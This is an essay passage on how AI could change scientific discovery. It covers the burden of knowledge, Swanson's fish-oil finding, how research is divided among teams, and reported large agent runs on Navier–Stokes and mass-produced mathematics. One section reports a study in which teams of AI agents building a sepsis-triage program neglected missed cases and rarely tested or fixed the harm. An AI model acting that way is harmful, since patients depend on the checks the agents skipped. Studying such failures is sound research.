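Jones concedes that productivity figures alone can't separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out. The number of patents per US research worker fell by about half after 1975, which he considers roughly consistent with the growth of teams. But I calculate that team growth at the US rate of 17% a decade would cut patents per person by only about 30%. Fishing out could account for some of the rest. It doesn't obviously explain why inventors start later or specialise more, so the burden of knowledge probably contributes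 too.

The difference between these explanations matters a great deal for AI. The burden of knowledge exists because each person has to learn from scratch, so a machine that can copy what it has learned would escape most of it. A shortage of easy discoveries is a fact about the problem and would slow down any researcher. The search for high-rank elliptic curves already looks like an example of such a shortage, since people using AI have found very few curves of the highest known rank despite an enormous number of attempts.

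Even for people, the burden need not always grow. Jones notes that a scientific revolution could simplify a field and so reduce what students have to learn. This may have happened in physics during the rise of quantum mechanics, when much of the older theory had become less useful. Jones and Bruce Weinberg later found that Nobel-winning physicists did their prize-winning work unusually young in that period.

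### The dispute over disruptive papers

Some researchers have tried to measure whether new work is becoming less original. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for *disruptiveness*. The score depends on how later papers cite a paper and its references:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *b* the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant scores close to 1, and one that adds to them scores close to −1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

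In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that errors in the data caused the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, then *b* and *c* are zero and the paper scores 1. Most of these papers did have references, but the database had missed them. If all other papers average zero, and the share with missing references falls from 10% to 2%, the average score falls from 0.10 to 0.02, an 80% decline with no change in the science. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains when they leave these papers out. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer, which also pushes scores towards zero.

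The original figures are therefore an unreliable measure of how much science has changed. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so average disruptiveness fell partly because researchers published many more ordinary papers. Even an undisputed decline would fit either explanation of falling productivity.

### When specialising pays

An example with invented numbers shows why people specialise and why copying changes the calculation. Suppose a career lasts 45 years, including training, and learning a whole field takes 30. A generalist has 15 years left for research, so three generalists have 45 between them. Three specialists who each learn a third of the field need only 10 years of training, which leaves 35 each, or 105 in total. Specialising therefore leaves more time for research as long as coordinating the three takes less than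 60 person-years.

If the field grows until it takes 45 years to learn, the generalists have no time left for research, while the specialists still have 30 years each.

Suppose that training an AI model on the original field takes the same effort as 30 years of study, and that each copy can then work for 45 years. Three copies provide 135 years of research, and a hundred copies provide 4,500, from the same 30 years of training. Training three specialist models, each on a third of the field, would also take 30 years in total, so specialising no longer saves any learning, and the specialists would still have to coordinate.

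In this example, humans specialised only because of a limit on learning, and copying a model removes that limit. The calculation makes three assumptions, none of which is entirely true: that a model can hold all of the field's knowledge, that everything worth knowing is available to train on, and that a broad model costs no more to run than a narrow one.

### Swanson and the unread connection

If specialists don't read one another's work, the scientific literature should contain connections that nobody has noticed, and a reader who covered all of it should be able to find them. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, tested this idea long before a machine could read everything. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers.

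According to *EpiphaNet*, a few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. Other papers, which didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson brought together 25 articles on fish oil and 34 on Raynaud's, and citations gave no clue that the two groups were related. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* reports that he called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge" and lists others he made, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

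A clinical trial soon followed. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time patients could spend in the cold before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46. Among patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another illness, researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's did come from another illness did not benefit.

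In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his method. The trial shows that his hypothesis was worth testing, but it was too small to establish a treatment, and few people followed it up. Fifteen years later, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reported that a search for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's found five. Three were about text mining, one was the original trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients with a particular blood disorder.

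Wren also shows why reading everything isn't enough. He used a computer to find which of 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms appeared together in 12.9 million medical records. About 10.9 million pairs did, and more than six billion didn't. Most of the pairs that didn't are connected indirectly, because a term like "blood", which appears in 17.5% of the records, links almost all the terms to each other. When Wren ranked the terms connected to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. In the same kind of ranking for migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more sophisticated ranking put both lower.

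Some of the terms above fish oil were already known to be related to Raynaud's, so a doctor working down the list would not have to test a thousand new ideas first, but would still have far too many to try. Wren adds that Swanson started from a suspected link between two particular things, rather than from the disease in search of any possible treatment. If so, something other than the literature search had already narrowed the possibilities considerably. A machine that reads everything avoids the burden of knowledge, but then has a very large hypothesis space to search.

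### Patel's question

By 2023, language models had been trained on far more text than Swanson had read, but they had made no comparable discoveries. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised so much had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice, for example, that a treatment for one condition should work for another.

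Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. His best guess was that discovery takes both knowledge and skill, and that the models had the knowledge but not quite enough skill. He expected biology to benefit first, because discoveries there depend more on knowing many facts. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested more simply that the models had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. He recalls this suggestion in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), though by then he was less sure of it.

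When Patel raised the question again in April 2025, the writer Scott Alexander replied that people can't do this either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps", but few notice that they share a root meaning luck until someone points it out. Checking a connection is easy, but there are too many pairs to check them all, so a discoverer needs good rules of thumb for choosing which to check. Patel objected that people do sometimes succeed. The archaeologist David Anthony, for instance, used shared words for wheels and carts to argue that many languages of Europe and India had a common source, years before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander thought Anthony had succeeded through years of work and good judgement, not simply by having all the words in memory.

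Wren's results support Alexander's point about the number of pairs. So does one of Patel's own examples, a man who noticed that magnesium might prevent migraines. This was evidently Swanson, who had a method for finding such links and didn't just notice this one by chance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the same conversation, pointed out instead that developers had not trained models to find new connections and had hardly tried to build systems that would look for them. Gwern, in the essay on daydreaming, suspected a deeper problem. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it, so he likened it to a person who can't form new memories. He knew of no such person who had made a major discovery.

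Gwern's argument also infers something about AI from human discovery, and it has since failed when tested on machines, at least in mathematics. The version of Claude that raised the bound on the zeta function's zeros combined several separate papers, relying on written notes and its context rather than on changes to its weights. Mathematicians had also seen other results of this kind by then. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, describe an autonomous solution to a problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that models could combine known techniques but still struggled to build theories. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later included a lot of theory, though much of it was already established.

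We can't tell from these results which of the other answers was right. The models became more skilful, as Amodei expected, but developers also trained them to reason and gave them tools and teams of subagents, as Kokotajlo had suggested. Even Cowen's answer has some support, since Jarred Sumner's main contribution to the zeta result was to ask for it and then keep asking. Nobody seems to have tested how far a model from 2023 would get with the same tools and encouragement.

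Medicine has produced fewer clear successes, although Amodei expected the life sciences to come first. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. This is the kind of connection Patel had in mind. Ripasudil had the hoped-for effect on cells in the laboratory, but that result is still a long way from a treatment.

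The difference between the fields probably has more to do with verifiers than with reading. Claude's subagents could test an idea about the zeta function within hours, whereas the fish oil trial ran for 17 weeks without settling the question. Slow tests also make it easier to argue about what counts as a discovery, and RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that this argument would go on for a long time.

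### What machines still have to learn

Copying a model passes on only the knowledge stored in it, and laboratories depend on much that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even that was not always enough.

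Amodei described a similar gap in his interview with Patel. Anthropic had spent about six months with biosecurity experts and found that some of the knowledge needed for laboratory work was scattered across many textbooks or not in any of them. An experienced biologist, for instance, can tell from how a procedure fails that the temperature was too low. The models of 2023 could supply such details only occasionally, and sometimes made them up. Choosing a research question can also depend on unwritten knowledge. Musslick and colleagues point out that scientists draw on their peers' opinions, which are often not available in a form that a machine can use.

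The problem test gives a mixed result for this kind of knowledge. Anyone who runs the procedure needs to know how a low temperature affects it, so the information is a requirement. People pass it on through practice and conversation partly because of human limits, since writing everything down takes time and journals rarely publish failed attempts. A robotic laboratory could record every temperature and every failure and share the records with all its machines. It would still have to make many of the mistakes itself first, because the human laboratories that had already made them kept no such records.

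AI models also have to catch up with research published after their training ends. If a paper takes up 10,000 tokens, a context window of a million tokens holds about a hundred papers, with no room left to reason about them. If a field has produced a thousand relevant papers since the model's cutoff, no single copy of the model can fit them all in its context window, so the copies must divide them up or work from summaries.

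This brings specialisation back in a much milder form. A chemist who wants to become a biologist needs years of training, but a copy of a model can swap one set of a hundred papers for another in minutes, for about $8. The copy therefore doesn't have to stay in one field, and can work on chemistry in the morning and biology in the afternoon.

### Specialised models and specialised roles

Good general models have often beaten specialised ones. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used carefully designed prompts to test GPT-4, a general model, on questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. It scored 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first and some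 solutions took days. A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini solved five of six in plain English within the contestants' time limit.

Specialised models do better when the relevant knowledge isn't in text. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, and its task would have been much harder if it had been trained only on text about proteins. Training on a narrow task can also help, as it did for the model that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained to predict which research ideas would work. But a general system doesn't have to contain specialist knowledge if it can use a specialised system as a tool. King gives the example of ChemCrow, which connects a language model to chemistry software.

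Many AI research systems also give their agents specialised roles, such as planner, programmer or critic. A role can help by giving an agent different instructions and material to work with, but the job title itself adds no knowledge. In 2024 Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on several families of models and found that assigning one generally did not improve answers to factual questions.

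Specialisation can also reduce running costs. A model that knows more usually has more weights, and using all of them on every question is expensive. Many developers avoid this with a design called a *mixture of experts*, in which a single model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. These "experts" need not specialise by subject as human ones do. When the French company Mistral examined its model Mixtral, it found that biology and philosophy papers went to much the same networks, and the choice of network seemed to depend more on grammar and layout than on topic.

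## Why scientists work in communities and whether AI agents must

AI models may need fewer specialist colleagues than people do, but scientific communities also split up large jobs, store the results, spread effort across rival approaches, criticise their members' work, and give people a reason to do research. A community of identical programs might still need some of these functions.

### Splitting the work and storing the results

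A job that would take one person a hundred years needs several people because nobody lives long enough to do it alone. A program doesn't age, but it still works at a limited speed, so anyone who wants the answer soon has to run several copies at once. Dividing labour therefore passes the problem test when time is short and different workers can do parts of the job at the same time.

Angere and Olsson (2016) point out that when groups split a question, they must pool their results at some stage, or nobody can answer the whole. People store results in journals and libraries partly because their knowledge dies with them. Copies of a model also need shared records, as Claude's agents did when they worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, but those records need not look like journals.

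Splitting the work also has a drawback, because each worker sees only part of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total computation, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computation. On financial analysis, which separates into parts easily, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent has the whole history in its context, while a team has to compress it into messages.

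Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task. That threshold comes from 2025 models, and the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is a rough guide at best.

### Spreading bets across approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence in 1787 favours the old phlogiston theory of burning by 51 to 49, until Lavoisier does an experiment at noon that reverses the odds. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on the phlogiston theory in the morning and on its rival in the afternoon. Each is being reasonable, but chemistry would do better with some people working on each theory.

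A team can improve its chance of solving a problem by splitting between two methods, even if one is less promising. Suppose that the team has a 0.8 chance of success if everyone uses method A and a 0.4 chance if everyone uses method B. If the team splits up and the methods succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance of success rises to 0.88. This assumes that splitting the team doesn't lower either method's chance. If it cut the two chances to 0.7 and 0.3, the total would be 0.79, slightly worse than keeping everyone on A.

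The gain also vanishes if both methods fail for the same reason. If B works only in cases where A works too, the chance of success stays at 0.8 no matter how the team divides itself.

Kitcher's own model includes the number of workers. Chemists want the structure of a molecule, and can either study it with X-rays or guess and build models. With *n* workers, a method's chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the most it could ever reach and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* workers in all, the best number to put on the better method is

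*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

If there are 20 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building, and *k* is 0.1, then 13 or 14 of them should use X-rays. The chance of success is then about 59%, compared with 52% if all 20 do. With six or fewer chemists, all of them should use X-rays.

The workers in this calculation could also be programs. A developer with thousands of agents has more reason to spread them across different approaches than a laboratory has to spread out six chemists, as long as the approaches really differ.

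The exact numbers deserve little trust. The research summary *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that slightly weakening two assumptions in models like Kitcher's changes their behaviour qualitatively. The summary's alternative treats research as the exploration of an unknown landscape. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who developed this approach, did not show that dividing labour helps a community gain knowledge. The calculation with A and B makes much weaker assumptions. It works whenever the second method sometimes succeeds where the first fails and splitting the team doesn't weaken either method too much.

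### When less communication helps

Researchers may also abandon a good approach because they hear about one another's bad luck. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman describes four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. Both get mildly discouraging results, which happens by chance 16% of the time. If all four hear about both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

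Zollman then simulated larger groups. When the researchers were arranged in a ring and each heard only from their two neighbours, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone else, but it took much longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that the ring's advantage is mostly confined to small groups with little data and two nearly equal treatments. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the ring always found the better treatment and full communication did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average,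 compared with 20 for full communication. Rosenstock and colleagues also think researchers have better remedies than ignoring good data, such as continuing to test both treatments or demanding more evidence before dropping one.

In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. He adds that in several experiments, groups searching for good solutions to difficult problems sometimes did better when their members had less information about one another. Communication can make people more alike. In a contest described in *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020), 733 programmers worked on an algorithm, and those who competed without communicating tried a much wider range of approaches.

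Frontier research is difficult, so it may well fall within the narrow range where the effect matters, but nobody has measured whether it does. If it does, slow communication has accidentally given human science some protection that agents with instant messaging lack. A developer can restore that protection by keeping some groups of agents apart, or more simply by telling some agents to continue with an approach that looks worse.

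### Credit and motivation

Nobody can tell all human scientists which approaches to pursue, so science needs another way to get people to work on unpopular ones. Kitcher asks whether scientists with "baser motives" might serve their community better than pure truth-seekers. Merton had argued in 1957 that scientists fight over who was first because recognition for original work is their main professional reward.

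Ambition can lead scientists to try different methods. Suppose ten chemists work on method A, which has a 0.8 chance of success, and will share the credit equally if they finish first. Each can expect about 0.08 of the credit. If one chemist leaves to work alone on method B, with a 0.4 chance of success, there is a 0.08 chance that only B will work and a 0.32 chance that both methods will work and the chemist will have to race the others. If the chemist won half of those races, the expected credit would be 0.24, so a selfish chemist moves and the community gets its second approach. Zollman reports that Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens both concluded that science's existing way of assigning credit is the best one for its purposes.

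An agent doesn't need credit as an incentive to work on an unlikely idea, because it will usually do so if its prompt tells it to. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who could direct every scientist, and a company has nearly that much control over its own agents. The need for credit as a motive therefore seems specific to people, although the people who direct the agents may still want it.

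### Criticism among copies

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that communities, rather than individuals, produce scientific knowledge, because people rarely notice their own background assumptions and need critics who don't share them. She holds that a practice can be both social and rational. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists her four conditions for criticism to work: places to publish it, shared standards, a community that responds to it, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members.

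A team of copies could formally meet all four conditions. The agents could have a message board and common standards, and could revise their work whenever another agent objected. But they would have the same background assumptions, which is the problem that criticism was supposed to solve. Among a thousand copies of a chemist who thought that air took no part in reactions, none would have objected to a paper that made the same assumption.

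*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than inaccurate ones. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Shared errors make voting among models much less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

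A perfect verifier would add roughly the difference between 84.3% and 98.4%, because it would need only one good attempt among many. Without a verifier, agreement among copies is weak evidence, since they may all have made the same mistake.

Criticism can still catch mistakes that only some copies make. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately and combined their answers, but by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe teams in which one agent proposes ideas, another looks for flaws, a third tests predictions against data and a fourth coordinates. They also warn that systems trained on the same material may converge on the same methods and reward the same results. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result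 in their experiment, which guards against fixation but not against assumptions the agents share.

The need for criticism comes from fallibility, so it passes the problem test. In mathematics, Lean can check individual steps, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Sciences without such a verifier need critics who differ from the author in some way that matters, which more copies of the same agent won't provide.

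### Who checks the whole?

A team can also fail because every member leaves a problem to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than an average of $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 people at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

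Teams were more willing to miss cases than single agents were. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How a model behaves alone or in one team is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

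Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the gap shrank to four points after statistical adjustment for the three behaviours. This fits what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each bystander leaves an emergency to the others. The evidence was weaker for the news task.

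The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Human bystanders may hold back out of embarrassment, but a similar failure can arise among copies of an agent for a different reason. Srinivasan and colleagues point to training that teaches agents to stay within their assigned task. The tasks weren't research, but a research team could fail in the same way if each agent assumed that another had checked how the parts fit together. Lean would expose such a gap in a proof, but in a laboratory project it might go unnoticed for a long time.

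### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest community of agents to have made a famous discovery worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Of the problem's four official versions, A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always moves smoothly, while C and D require an example of a breakdown under a smooth outside force.

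OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved versions C and D of the problem. On 1 September 2026 its staff heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Since 28 August they had been training a new model that was unusually good at mathematics, so they tried it on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that agents would look for both answers whichever one the model rated more likely.

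Staff also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown that occurs with no outside force.

Because of this success, OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Staff moved agents over from the other prize problems, showed them the Euler solution and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these on to other groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared the staff to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups".

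On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, one of the groups that had received these insights found a proof. The group had about 10,000 agents running at once. In the solution, the fluid spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner and faster vortex, while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of their output was probably work they did alone.

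They also drew on an earlier human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built breakdowns out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and together they form a cascade that breaks down. By 2023 the two had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was too rough to count for the prize. The remaining step was to make it smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI relied heavily on their work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two the heroes of the story.

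Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge were extending the same strategy with help from several AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and they announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result. OpenAI later realised that the rumour had been about them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work, and whether it had benefited from their private material in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out, however, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledges that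 they proved their Euler result first.

The dispute resembles the priority disputes that Merton described. The agents had no stake in who came first, but their developer chose the problem because of a rumour about rivals. The agents also relied on work that people had published partly for credit. If mathematicians now withhold promising ideas until they have finished developing them, future agents will have less to read.

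### Did the problem need 10,000 agents?

OpenAI's run shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem without interfering with one another so much that they can't make progress. But OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller group using the same model and prompts, so the run doesn't establish that thousands were necessary.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. The actual total is probably lower because some agents joined later. If the proof needed close to that much work, only a large group could have finished it within a week. But many agents may have repeated one another's work or pursued ideas that failed. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, or roughly seven months for one agent.

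The size of the group may reflect OpenAI's budget and hurry more than what the equations required. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. A company that can afford this and thinks its rivals are close has little reason to find out whether a tenth of the agents would be enough. Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function took about 60 subagents, though that was a different and probably easier problem.

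Kitcher's curve gives the chance of success for each number of workers, and OpenAI has published one point on it. To measure others, someone could run the same AI model as one agent with good notes, as 100 agents, and as 10,000, using the same total number of tokens each time. Half of the larger teams could work in separate groups that occasionally pool their insights, and half could share everything from the start. If 100 agents did as well as 10,000 on the same token budget, the extra 9,900 would only have made the work faster.

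## When cheap trials can replace forethought

Human scientists usually think hard before they test anything. Whether an AI scientist must do the same depends largely on how much each test costs, because a company that can afford thousands of tests doesn't have to choose them as carefully as a scientist who can afford ten.

### The cost rule

Suppose each trial costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out. A success then takes 1/*p* trials on average, so its expected cost is *c*/*p*. Forethought that raises the chance of success from *p* to *q* is worth at most

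*c*(1/*p* − 1/*q*).

If a compound picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and one picked after careful study has a 1 in 100 chance, the study saves 9,900 trials on average. Those trials would cost $9,900 at $1 each, or $9.9 billion at $1 million each. A month of a chemist's time, at perhaps $15,000, is worth paying for only in the second case. If the chemist has to think again before each of the 100 trials, the thinking saves money only if it costs less than $99 per trial in the first case, or $99 million in the second.

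AI also changes the price of thinking. If a program can do the chemist's month of study for $100, the study is worth doing even when trials cost $1 each. Where AI makes thinking cheaper but not experiments, the rule implies that an AI scientist should think more before each experiment than a human would.

Trials also take time. At one trial a day, 10,000 trials take 27 years, but a laboratory that can run 1,000 at once would expect a success in under two weeks. However, the results of one trial can't guide the design of others in the same batch. And if a treatment takes four years to show an effect, a thousand simultaneous trials still take four years.

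### Four thousand problems in mathematics

Mathematicians try hard to judge which problems are ready to be solved, since a bad choice can waste years. In October 2026 OpenAI largely skipped this step. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

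OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the computation for an average result at about three hours on ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. They also report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

The model attempted about 11 problems for each one on which it made progress. If the failures cost as much as the successes, which OpenAI did not say, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. Knowing in advance which problems the model could make progress on would therefore have saved at most about $10,000 per result. The same foresight would save nearly twenty years of work per result for a mathematician who has the same odds and spends two years on each problem. Judging ripeness is thus mostly a response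 to a human limit, at least for problems that a model can attempt in an afternoon.

Trying many problems replaced only part of the judgement involved. Earlier mathematicians had already posed the problems and judged them interesting. In each attempt, the model still relied on what it had learned, because unguided search through possible proofs fails. The most famous result in the release was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. This result also needed more than a cheap attempt. Leech and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, it didn't come from the standard procedure.

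The cost of a trial should also include checking its result. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript led to the withdrawal of that manuscript and two others that depended on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. By their count, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the rest, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some "could have issues". If a specialist paid $2,000 a week needs two weeks to check such a manuscript, the check costs $4,000, which is more than it cost to run the model that found the result.

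The critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its method. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he suggests that the system might only be a clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be verified, with no generality beyond that field. Marcus thought a failure rate was missing, but the number of problems attempted gives a rough one. The results can't show how well the approach would work where checking is slow, though the cost rule gives a reason to expect it to work less well there.

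### Robot laboratories

A proof checker responds within seconds. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the search for new materials, where a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and an attempt to make the material can take months. Someone then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

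King's team made an early measurement of how much forethought saves in a laboratory. In 2004 they had a robot work out what certain yeast genes do by testing which nutrients let yeast grow when a gene was missing. Choosing each experiment to separate the remaining hypotheses as cheaply as possible cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. However, the program that used this method chose experiments only about as well as people did.

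The robot Adam, which King's team described in 2009, could start more than a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. It tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 enzymes, and found support for 12 that previously had no evidence. Despite this capacity, Adam used logic and existing knowledge of yeast to decide which genes to examine.

King contrasts Adam with its successor Eve, which screened possible drugs and used each set of results to choose what to test next, without Adam's emphasis on competing explanations. Many recent autonomous laboratories work more like Eve. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that its system CRESt had explored more than 900 chemical recipes and run 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. The best fuel-cell catalyst it found combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure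 palladium.

Trials are cheaper still when they fit into tiny wells on a plastic plate. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. A robotic laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. GPT-5 could try thousands of mixtures in each round, but it could use earlier results to plan a new round only five times. The team worked with a single protein, so the saving may not carry over to others.

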